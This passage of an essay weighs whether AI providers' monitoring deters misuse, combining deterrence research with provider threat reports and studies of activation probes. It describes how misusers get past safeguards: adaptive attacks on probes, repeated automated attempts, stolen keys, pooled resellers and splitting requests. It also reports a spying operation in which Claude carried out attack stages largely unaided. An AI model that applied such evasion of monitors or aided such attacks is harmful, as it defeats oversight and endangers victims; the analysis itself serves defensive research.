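| Trial | Follow-up | New arrest: ordinary probation | New arrest: swift sanctions | Probation revoked: ordinary probation | Probation revoked: swift sanctions |
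|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 12 months | 47% | 21% | 15% | 7% |
| Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas | 650 days | 44% | 40% | 22% | 26% |
| Delaware | 18 months | 56% | 53% | 21% | 30% |

Outside Hawaii, arrests fell so little that chance could explain the drops. Poor execution doesn't seem to be the reason, since most violations in the four-state trial led to a hearing, usually within a week. Kleiman thought the trials had imposed too rigid a design on local courts, while Alm blamed departures from his model and insisted that HOPE had never relied on sanctions alone. Roodman found no agreement among the experts.

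In a review of deterrence research, Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first in importance, its speed second and its severity third. HOPE gives only weak support for putting speed second. It made punishment both faster and more certain, and added a personal warning from a judge, so even its success in Hawaii does not establish that speed was responsible. The later trials suggest that quick and likely punishment can still change behaviour very little.

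### The case for severity

Some scholars think the emphasis on certainty is a mistake. Van den Haag, whom Mendes and McDonald quote, argued that "any deterrent impact of certainty depends on the level of severity". *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* cites his historical explanation for the views of Beccaria and Bentham, which is that eighteenth-century penalties were extremely harsh but courts applied them haphazardly, so reformers naturally asked for more certainty. By the same reasoning, a system with good detection and trivial penalties would need more severity, and some AI providers may be closer to that position.

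Severe penalties can also make punishment less certain. Ross observed that officials resist applying penalties they consider extreme, citing late eighteenth-century Britain, where courts often passed death sentences but the authorities seldom carried them out. If an AI company's only response to a confirmed breach were to call the police, its reviewers would probably confirm fewer breaches.

Mendes and McDonald blame statistical methods for the weak evidence that severity deters crime. Many researchers added together the effects of the arrest rate, the conviction rate and sentence length, as if each influenced crime separately. Such a model assumes that an extra year in prison deters as much where police catch nobody as where they catch everyone. In deterrence theory, the three are multiplied. Mendes and McDonald reviewed 39 analyses from 33 published studies. Of the 24 that multiplied the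 terms, 15 found that severity deterred crime, while almost none of those that added them did.

They then applied both methods to 1970 data from about 30 American states. Allowing for offenders who escaped punishment, the expected prison time averaged 1.82 months per robbery, six days per burglary and three days per larceny. When they multiplied the terms, longer sentences were associated with less robbery and burglary, but not with less larceny.

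This is a fair criticism of the early research, but the 1970 figures have the same problems of cause and measurement that Durlauf and Nagin describe. The criticism also doesn't apply to the better studies of sentencing, because they don't depend on whether certainty and severity are added or multiplied. The young people in Florida faced some risk of arrest both before and after they turned 18, so if certainty and severity multiply, the harsher penalties should have deterred at least some of them. Defenders of severity can argue at most that the risk was too low for the effect to show.

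Laboratory experiments give more support to severity as a deterrent. In *Theft and Deterrence*, Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2011) gave 116 school and university students in Oregon 13 chances to steal up to $8 from an anonymous classmate. Thieves who got caught had to return the money and pay a fine. Nearly half of the students stole every time. Raising the chance of getting caught by five percentage points made theft 1.5 points less likely when the fine was $2 and 2.5 points less likely when it was $3. Raising the fine also reduced theft more when the chance of getting caught was higher, so certainty and severity strengthened each other, as van den Haag had argued.

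Harbaugh and colleagues conclude that the students reacted more strongly to the fine than to the risk. In their simplest model, however, a 1% rise in the chance of getting caught reduced theft by 0.4%, while a 1% rise in the fine reduced it by 0.3%. Caught thieves also lost what they had stolen, which should make certainty matter more. With the average theft at $3.82 and the average fine at $2.12, the formula for forfeited gains, (B + F)/F, implies that a risk-neutral thief would respond about 2.8 times as strongly to certainty as to the fine. The students responded only about 1.3 times as strongly, which would make sense if many of them disliked risk.

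Severity deterred more than certainty in an experiment with 139 students at the University of Queensland. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) had them choose, over 30 rounds, between paying to comply with a rule and risking an inspection and a fine. She varied the risk and the fine in opposite directions to keep the average loss the same. For example, a 20% chance of losing $10 and a 40% chance of losing $5 both have an average loss of $2. When breaking the rule was cheaper on average, students generally complied more if the fine was large and inspections were rare. A separate test classed 83% of the students as risk averse, and Becker's model predicts that a large penalty will deter such people more than a likely one.

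The students may differ from the people criminologists study. Friesen cites an earlier experiment by Block and Gerety in which students responded more to the size of a fine and prisoners more to the chance of detection. She argues that students may be the better guide to offences such as fraud. Some people who misuse AI models, such as a dangerously curious science student, probably have more in common with Friesen's participants than with burglars.

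Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, cast doubt on the idea that criminals' taste for risk reconciles these results with the field studies. Their experiment ruled out any effect of delay or stigma. Risk-averse participants did respond more to severity, but risk seekers responded more to certainty only when sanctions were so heavy and frequent that offending lost money on average. Discounting, stigma or the loss of criminal gains may better explain why criminals respond more to certainty, if they do.

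Recent work has moved toward studying the certainty, severity and speed of punishment together. In an essay about their new book, *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), two criminologists complain that most research overlooks how the three interact. Police in Boston had already combined certainty and severity in a programme called Operation Ceasefire. They called gang members to meetings and warned them that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Many cities copied the approach. In High Point, North Carolina, early reports described very large effects, but later estimates were much smaller.

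### From common crimes to rare plots

Researchers can measure the effect of a patrol because crime is common. A simple comparison needs roughly 1,500 offences in the control group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall. Plots to kill large numbers of people are far too rare for anyone to run the equivalent of a hot-spot trial on whether monitoring by AI providers deters them.

Even an effect of the same size would be less useful against catastrophic AI misuse. Cutting calls to the police by 13% is a real achievement for a city, even though most of the calls still come in. If monitoring dissuaded one in ten of the people who wanted to start an epidemic, the other nine could still cause a catastrophe, and the one who gave up would probably be the least committed.

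Each increase in severity deters less than the last, and someone who plans mass murder already faces the law's maximum penalty, life in prison or execution, so raising severity offers little. Governments and companies can still change the chance of getting caught. Studies of ordinary crime may understate how much that chance can deter, since a robbery is over in minutes, while a plot that takes months gives the plotter many more occasions to worry about detection.

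The most impressive results, from New Jersey and Hawaii, came from people whom the authorities had already identified and could easily check on. Roodman cautions that most crimes are much harder to monitor. Users of a commercial AI model are like probationers in being easy to monitor, since the provider can inspect every request and respond within seconds. But they may have signed up under a false name, they can leave whenever they like, and the provider can't jail them.

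Whether an offence happens in view also matters. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud, which depend less on whether an officer is nearby, changed less. Planning an attack with a chatbot is closer to fraud because a patrol would never notice it, and the provider may be the only one able to detect it.

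## How likely an AI provider is to catch misuse

Every request to a commercial AI model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can observe misuse better than police can observe most crimes. But much has to happen before a suspicious request leads to a penalty for the person who sent it.

### A good classifier and a small chance of punishment

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the people who misuse a model. Reviewers have time to examine 30% of those cases, and they judge half of the ones they examine to be malicious. The provider can tie 40% of the malicious cases to a real person, and half of the people it identifies face some action, such as a visit from the police. The chance that a misuser faces a personal consequence is then

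0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.027, or 2.7%

These numbers are invented, but they show why a good classifier doesn't guarantee a credible threat. Even a perfect classifier would raise the result only to 3%, while doubling the share of cases that reviewers examine would raise it to 5.4%.

A ban doesn't require the last two steps, so if the provider bans everyone whom reviewers judge malicious, the chance of a ban is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%. If the classifier blocks whatever it flags, 90% of misusers run into a block, so a system can obstruct most misusers even if it punishes few of them.

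In the earlier example, a user who dreaded a penalty of 500 gave up once the chance of being caught passed about 12%, so a 2.7% chance would not deter this user.

An average can also hide large differences between misusers. If 90 out of 100 are careless and face a 50% chance of a ban, while ten are careful and face a 1% chance, the average is about 45%, which is far too high for the careful ten. Someone who knows how to get past a classifier probably also knows how to hide their identity, so the most capable misusers are likely to be hard to catch at several steps.

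### What current detectors catch

A provider can monitor conversations by having a second language model read them, but doing this at every step is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity while it works. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe scores every token, or fragment of text, for signs of harmful hacking. With an extra processor to run it, the probe slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%.

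The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks (single requests, actions or explanations) in the test conversations. A monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers had set the probe to flag at most 5% of a separate set of harmless conversations.

Neither figure is a share of people. A misuser who produces many harmful chunks gives the probe many chances, so the probe could catch more than 93.1% of misusers. But the 93.1% covers only chunks with a clear label, which leaves out the hardest cases. A language model labelled the chunks by working through a series of questions about Reflection AI's rules, and it gave no label where the possible answers led to different verdicts.

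Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that people had devised against Beam. The attacks' estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% if every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the response counted as blocked. Because these were replays, the attackers could not adjust to the probe.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that such adjustments matter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the monitors Google now runs on its Gemini models. The paper's best system used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model. This system made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margin was uncertain. But the paper's techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defences.

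Attackers succeed more often when they keep trying. When Reflection AI ran an automated attacker against Beam with 100 harmful hacking goals, the attacker achieved half of them within 30 queries each and 84% within 256. But each failed query also gives the provider evidence against the account, if the provider tracks failed queries.

### Ten misusers among a million users

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a million people use a model and ten of them misuse it. If Reflection AI's two rates applied to users, the probe would flag about nine of the ten misusers and about 50,000 harmless people. About one in 5,400 flagged users would be a misuser.

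Ordinary users would set off the probe less than 5% of the time, because Reflection AI tested it on harmless conversations chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones. But false alarms accumulate over many conversations. If each harmless conversation had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 5% of people with 50 conversations would still get at least one.

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 50,000 false flags would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Providers therefore add further automated checks before a person looks at a flag. The table shows what would happen if each check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently.

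| Number of checks | Misusers still flagged (of 10) | Harmless users still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 125 |

Three such checks would leave few enough cases for a small team to read in a few days if their mistakes were independent, but real checks tend to make the same mistakes. If the first check flags a vaccine researcher's questions, the second probably will too, and a misuser who sounds like a vaccine researcher may get past both.

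A provider can also raise the threshold for flagging a request, which spares harmless users but misses more misusers. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, harmless requests. That is sensible for a product with a huge number of users, but it lowers the chance that misuse is flagged in the first place.

### Requests with an innocent explanation

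Reviewers can read a whole conversation and still not know what the user intends. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful hacking requests closely resemble common requests from people defending computer systems. In biology, the same experiment may help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that nobody can reliably infer a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. Anthropic thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

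Sometimes even users don't know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

In other cases the harm lies outside the conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and nothing in any single exchange showed how the studio made its money or that it was deceiving its customers, so a reviewer who read only the chats would have had little reason to judge them malicious.

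These difficulties affect punishment more than blocking. A provider can refuse a doubtful request without accusing anyone, and a legitimate scientist who is refused loses some time. The provider needs much better evidence to report someone to the police. Users whose intent is hardest to judge are therefore likely to be refused but face no further consequences.

### Missing records and borrowed accounts

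Investigators also need records, but some business services have arrangements under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't later search the account's history for a pattern. Anthropic found that one platform had used such an arrangement to hide what its users were doing. Under a newer rule, the company keeps 30 days of data for its most capable models, which closes much of this gap for them. If an attack comes to light after two months, there may still be no record of it unless a classifier flagged something at the time.

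A provider's records cover only its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. Each company may then see only a part that looks harmless. Companies can put the parts together only if they share what they find, and they have to suspect something before they share it.

Resellers make it harder to link an account to a person. Anthropic investigated one account that turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Closing such an account punishes the reseller, but the customer who misused the model loses a supplier and may never learn that anyone noticed. Pooled access also makes misuse harder to spot. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warns that tools which combine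 many accounts can hide what individual users do, and suggests that providers look for technical traces of the pooling services themselves.

Stolen access makes the misuser harder to identify, because the evidence points to an innocent customer. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has found attackers stealing access to paid AI services. If the provider closes the account, the penalty falls on the customer, while the thief looks for another login.

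Investigators sometimes work out who is responsible. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a digital advertising agency in France, partly because the sites shared infrastructure. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One group gave itself away by uploading a report on its own aims and methods to ChatGPT, and OpenAI concluded that its members probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI could not establish exactly which institution the second group belonged to. Even for the first group, it had identified only a kind of employer, not a name that the police could use.

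### Weeks to act, hours to do harm

Misusers may achieve their aims before a provider acts. Anthropic found that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used one stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Some break-ins were much faster, and in one the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

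Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable, so these delays may not be typical. But they show that a misuser can be much more likely to be caught eventually than to be caught in time. If a provider has a 5% chance each day of finding and closing a misuser's account, the chance of doing so within 30 days is about 79%, but someone who finishes in a day faces only a 5% chance.

Slow detection is less of a problem when the project is slow. Anthropic disrupted several propaganda operations before they had built an audience, because the operators used Claude to plan their campaigns and write material in advance. A plot that takes months of laboratory work would also give investigators time, if the plotter kept using the model. A provider can stop a quick task in time only by blocking the request.

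### What companies report about the people they catch

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of banned users. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, which the company found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers matched each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed and the actual or potential damage.

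According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the same research, 560 of the 832 users used AI to prepare for an attack, such as by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already broken into, but those users had higher risk scores on average.

The most dangerous users did not necessarily use the most techniques. The median user used 16, while a spying operation that received the maximum risk score used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The operation differed mainly in that Claude carried out and linked the stages of an attack with little human help. A monitor that looked for unusually many or varied techniques could easily have ranked it below less dangerous accounts. Anthropic has since begun developing ways to detect this kind of automation.

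The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers are using AI for riskier work, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. In principle, better detection could explain all of it. For example, there might be 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk misusers in each half-year. If Anthropic caught 400 low-risk and 200 higher-risk misusers in the first half, the higher-risk group would make up 33% of those caught. If it caught 400 low-risk and 510 higher-risk misusers in the second half, that share would rise to 56%, even though the misusers had not changed.

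Other companies publish case studies with fewer numbers. OpenAI's June report on the two Chinese groups omits the number of accounts the company banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Google's threat researchers say the company disables malicious accounts, but their May report gives no count. All of these cases show that providers can catch organised and fairly skilled groups, but not how often they do.

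### The missing denominator

The detection rate is the share of misusers a provider catches, but nobody knows how many misusers there are. The 832 accounts are only the bans for which Anthropic had enough detail to analyse. Even if they were all the hackers Anthropic had caught, there could have been 1,040 hackers, for a detection rate of 80%, or 83,200, for a rate of 1%. A would-be offender who read that a company had banned 832 people would learn that bans happen, but not how likely they were to be caught.

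Tips from outsiders reveal some of the misuse that providers miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation of a gang in Cambodia. Anthropic identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group.

A provider could use tips from outsiders to estimate its detection rate. If outsiders named 40 abusive accounts and the provider's monitoring had already flagged ten of them, that would suggest a rate of about 25%. The estimate would be reliable only if outsiders and the provider found accounts independently, and only for misuse that outsiders can see, such as fake news sites and scams. Someone quietly studying pathogens may leave no public traces.

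Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts works for common kinds of misuse but not for rare ones. With ten misusers among a million users, a sample of 10,000 accounts would most likely include none of them.

Planted test accounts avoid this problem because the provider knows how many there are. Testers would sign up like anyone else and act out realistic misuse without the reviewers' knowledge, with safeguards to keep dangerous answers from spreading. The provider could then count how many accounts its classifier flagged, how many the reviewers judged malicious and how many it banned, and time each step. If it banned 15 of 60 planted accounts, the estimated chance of a ban would be 25%, with a margin of error from about 16% to 37%, which is imprecise but far more informative than a list of bans.

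Such a test would measure only the steps up to a ban, unless the police agreed to take part. Its result would also depend on the testers' skill. With sixty careless testers, it would measure how well the provider catches careless people, so it should include some who try as hard to avoid detection as a serious attacker would.

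## Whether would-be misusers believe they will be caught

The real chance of a ban affects would-be misusers' decisions only through what they believe about it. Suppose two people consider asking an AI model for help with the same crime, and each faces a 20% chance of a ban. The one who believes the chance is 60% gives up, while the one who believes it is 2% goes ahead.

Beliefs about the risk of punishment seem to affect behaviour. Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, reviewed surveys and found that, with few exceptions, people who thought punishment more likely or its consequences worse reported committing less crime. The link is often weak. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites a study in which differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. Nagin also noted that researchers knew very little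 about whether policies change what people believe.

### What people know about the risk

For *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) phoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban US counties and asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was in their county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They then compared the answers with official records. Of their 20 estimates of the link between actual and perceived punishment, two were positive, one was negative and 17 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at the usual 5% level.

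Criminals and non-criminals did not differ significantly in their responses, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. This suggests that the mismatch between perceived and actual punishment is not just due to law-abiding residents having no reason to know the facts. A later study, *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022), again found that perceptions did not match the actual certainty, severity and speed of punishment.

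These results are hard to reconcile with the studies in which extra patrols reduced crime. One likely explanation is that people can see a police officer on the corner but not a county's arrest rate. An AI provider's detection rate is even harder to observe, since even the provider may not know it.

Tyler observes that legal systems rely heavily on people overestimating their chances of getting caught. He also cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that a risk below about 30% has little or no influence on behaviour. The exact figure surely depends on the crime and the penalty, but if it is roughly right, publishing a low detection rate could weaken deterrence. Suppose users believe that a misuser has a 40% chance of a ban, and the real chance is 13.5%, as in the invented example in the previous section. Publishing the real figure would lower the perceived risk from above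 Paternoster's threshold to well below it. If users instead believed the chance was 5%, publishing the real figure would raise their estimates, but not to 30%.

A provider with a low detection rate therefore has a reason to be vague, for instance by announcing that it reviews accounts and may contact the police, without saying how often. But people interpret a vague threat in light of what they already believe, so a nervous user may expect the provider to contact the police while a confident one assumes it won't. Users who overestimate their chance of being caught will also do so only until they test the threat.

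### Learning from getting away with it

Offenders revise their estimates of the chance of being caught after each offence. *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) found that young offenders arrested for a single crime rated that chance 6.3% higher than they would have without the arrest. More experienced offenders responded less.

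In their Bayesian model, people combine what they already believe with new evidence. In a simple version, a person estimates the chance of being caught from n past cases, c of which ended in capture. The cases may include friends' experiences and news stories.

estimate before the offence = c / n

estimate after getting caught = (c + 1) / (n + 1)

estimate after getting away with it = c / (n + 1)

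A novice who knows of four cases, one of which ended in capture, starts by estimating a 25% chance of being caught. Getting caught raises the estimate to 40%, and getting away with it lowers the estimate to 20%. An experienced offender who knows of 40 cases, ten of which ended in capture, also starts at 25%, but getting caught raises the estimate only to 27%, and getting away with it lowers the estimate only to 24%.

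Several undetected offences in a row can change a novice's decision about whether to offend. After five, the novice's estimate of the chance of being caught is one in nine, or 11%. The user in the earlier example who dreaded the penalty would try only if that chance was below about 12%. At 25%, this person would not make a seriously dangerous request. But five borderline requests without consequences could lower the estimate enough for the person to try, if they took those requests as evidence about the dangerous one.

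Anwar and Loughran's results suggest that offenders apply what they learn from an arrest for one type of crime to other types, at least partly. After an arrest for an aggressive crime, young offenders also thought they were more likely to get caught for crimes that bring in money, although this increase may have been slightly smaller.

AI models make it unusually easy to test the risk of being caught. A would-be burglar can't learn much about that risk without breaking into a house, but a user can type a mildly suspicious question and see whether anything happens. People who overestimate the risk and never test it don't discover their mistake, so exaggerated fears probably last longest among those least inclined to offend.

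A user who hears nothing from the provider may also assume that their misuse has gone unnoticed. If a provider flags a request but closes the account three weeks later, the user may count every request in between as a success. Investigators have good reasons not to alert the user, since a suspect who knows about an investigation may destroy evidence or move elsewhere. But in the meantime the user perceives less risk, just when the provider has become most likely to act.

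Whole groups of offenders can learn in the same way, as British drivers seem to have done after the Road Safety Act of 1967. Nagin describes two reviews of police crackdowns on offences such as drunk driving and drug dealing. The crackdowns generally reduced offending at first, but the effect usually began to fade while they were still under way, which the criminologist Lawrence Sherman called "initial deterrence decay". In some places, part of the effect outlasted the crackdown. If AI users respond similarly, a provider that announces stricter monitoring will see the largest effect in the first weeks, unless people keep hearing of others who were caught.

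### Warnings on hacked computers and pornography sites

Maimon and colleagues (2014) tested whether a warning at the moment of the offence changes what people do. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, they set up computers for hackers to break into, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another. Some of the computers showed a warning banner to anyone who got in. They recorded 1,058 intrusions in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second.

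The banner made intrusions shorter, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders keep offending but limit what they do to reduce their risk. The banner shortened repeat intrusions less on computers with a lot of bandwidth. These computers are probably worth more to intruders, and Becker's model predicts that a given threat deters less when the gain is larger.

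The experiment could not show whether a warning prevents a first break-in, because intruders saw the banner only after breaking in. It may also have counted automated programs, which don't read warnings. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*) note that critics doubt whether such experiments can distinguish these programs from human intruders. If nine in ten intrusions were automated and the banner deterred half of the human intruders, the total would fall by only 5%, which would be easy to miss. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested a message about surveillance, and Moneva and Leukfeldt list it among the studies that found no effect on the number of intrusions.

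In two Australian experiments, warnings reduced the number of attempts. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues studied people trying to reach "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. The researchers built a working bodybuilding website, advertised it to young men on social media, and placed an advertisement for a fake pornography site on it. Of the 419 people who clicked on that advertisement, some went straight to the fake site's entrance page, while others first saw one of four full-screen warnings, chosen at random. Anyone who then tried to enter got a message that the site was down for maintenance.

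Without a warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with 48% of those warned that viewing the material "may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest". A warning that police may use IP addresses to track users was almost as effective. The other two warnings, about harm to viewers and to the women shown, had less effect.

Fear of the police probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. The least effective warning didn't mention the police, yet 38% of the users who saw it turned away, compared with 27% of those who saw no warning. The interruption or the thought of doing harm may have deterred some users. Each group had only 65 to 100 people, so comparisons between the warnings are rough.

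*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes the second experiment, which used a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Some of the 528 participants saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the warning alone and 38% of those who also saw a short animation of police arresting a man for uploading an image.

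CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of crime-prevention programmes, rates these warnings as effective based on the two trials. The warnings reduced attempts to enter two sites, but the researchers measured only whether each man clicked "enter", so some who turned back may have looked for similar material elsewhere.

The arrest warning was vague. It gave no probability of arrest and did not even state that the material was illegal in Australia. Its effect shows that an imprecise threat can work, at least on men who clicked on an advertisement while browsing a fitness site, but not whether a precise one would have worked better. Someone who has spent months planning an attack has had far more time to think about the police and is less likely to be deterred by a warning.

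### Advertisements to people buying cyberattacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to disconnect a rival from an online game. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning young people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal.

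*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American targets, using an index that set both countries at 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the British trend line had a slope of 3.2 and the American one a slope of 5.3. During the advertising campaign the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British one fell to −0.1. Attacks on British targets stopped growing but did not fall much. The researchers think the advertisements mostly put off new customers rather than existing ones.

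The researchers also doubt that the advertisements worked by making people more afraid of getting caught. Booter users commonly told one another that the attacks did little harm and were effectively legal, and the researchers think the campaign undermined those claims. Correcting such claims would have much less effect on someone seeking help with a biological weapon, who already knows that this is a serious crime.

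Later campaigns were less successful. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven of them in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using similar countries without campaigns for comparison. Five had no statistically significant effect on the number of attacks. One in Portugal coincided with a 36% fall and one in the Netherlands with a 30% rise. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British result may have been partly due to police visiting potential offenders at home at the same time.

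Their study could have missed a moderate effect, though. The five non-significant estimates ranged from a 27% fall to a 14% rise. The advertisements also reached only people in the countries concerned, while many attackers live abroad. In records from one booter, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, a campaign that persuaded Dutch customers to launch 20% fewer attacks would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by about 10%.

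Police have also tried to make the whole market feel unsafe. In December 2022 and May 2023, an international operation seized 62 booter web addresses, and the National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned people who registered. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, afterwards expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier, when they mostly dismissed the British police as lacking skill and capacity. But few posts discussed the subject.

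Of the 48 booters that police closed in the first round, 23 did not return, and one operator wrote that the income had become too risky because more police action was coming. But the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. The second round had no clear effect. New booters may have replaced those that left, or customers may have found other ways to attack. Such replacement is less likely for a rare and difficult crime. If one of the few people planning a biological attack gives up out of fear, there may be nobody to take their place.

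### What AI misusers seem to believe

The evidence on people who misuse AI is mostly indirect. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied AI use among cybercriminals, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that criminals who adopt AI mostly use mainstream products rather than tools made for crime. Someone who greatly feared being caught through a provider's records would presumably avoid them.

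But these criminals may have little to fear from the records, because they mostly use AI for ordinary programming tasks, such as checking code for errors. Such requests look innocent even if the finished program is not. Their choice of product is therefore weak evidence of whether they would expect to get away with a plainly dangerous request. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that the models' safeguards limit new kinds of harm, so deterrence by denial, or simply blocked requests, may matter as much as fear.

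Anthropic reported in September 2026 that sophisticated and persistent misusers "continuously test our safeguards" and try to evade detection. They evidently know that the company is watching but continue anyway, perhaps because they think they can reduce the risk of being caught enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

Others seem much less worried. One French-speaking criminal linked to ShinyHunters used Claude while developing a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French national police. The same person left login details and the address of one of their own servers exposed inside a victim's systems. The Chinese group that uploaded a report on its own aims to ChatGPT was similarly careless. Such mistakes could reflect a belief that getting caught is unlikely, but people also make them through haste or ignorance.

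These cases are biased evidence on deterrence because they include only people who went ahead. A survey like Kleck's would avoid this problem. Researchers could describe a harmful request, ask people how likely a provider is to notice it, close the account or tell the police, and compare the answers with what happens to planted test accounts.

### Giving up or hiding

A person who fears getting caught can abandon the plan or conceal it better. In many Hack Forums posts about denial-of-service attacks after the first round of booter seizures, users reminded others not to mention the subject or pointed out that the attacks were illegal. Many other posts discussed protection services, new methods of attack or VPNs, which can hide a user's location. A researcher who counted only open discussion of attacks could mistake this caution for a fall in crime.

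Whether a warning helps an AI provider can depend on whether it makes would-be misusers give up or take precautions. Suppose that 100 people plan to misuse a model and the provider would catch half of them. A prominent warning persuades 20 to give up and another 50 to take precautions that cut their chance of being caught to 10%, while the remaining 30 carry on as before. The provider now catches 15 of the careless misusers and five of the careful ones. The number of undetected misusers has risen from 50 to 60, but the provider could mistake the drop in bans from 50 to 20 for a success.

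In general, let s be the share of misusers who give up and h the share who start hiding. Let c be the usual chance of being caught and c′ the chance for someone who hides. The warning increases undetected misuse if

h(c − c′) > s(1 − c)

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A warning is most likely to backfire when detection is good but easy to evade. If hiding doesn't work, so that c′ equals c, the left side is zero and every person who gives up is a clear gain.

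The formula counts a misuser who hides as no less dangerous than a careless one, which is often too pessimistic. Someone who disguises the purpose of every question may get vaguer answers, and someone who spreads a project over several accounts has to explain it again in each one. Like the intruders who left sooner after seeing a banner, these people still offend but achieve less per attempt. This reduces the damage a fraudster does, but it may only delay someone who needs just one successful attack.

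None of the warning experiments described here involved AI users, but a provider could easily run one. Whenever a classifier blocked a request, the provider could randomly show the user a plain refusal or a refusal with a notice that staff may review the account and report serious cases to the police. If 40% of users normally rephrase a blocked request and the notice reduced this to 30%, about 350 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The provider would also have to check whether users who saw the notice were more likely to open new accounts or break the request into harmless-looking parts. Most participants would be curious or innocent, so the provider would learn little about determined attackers, and the notice might discourage some scientists from asking legitimate questions.

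## What being caught costs: bans, referral to police and prosecution

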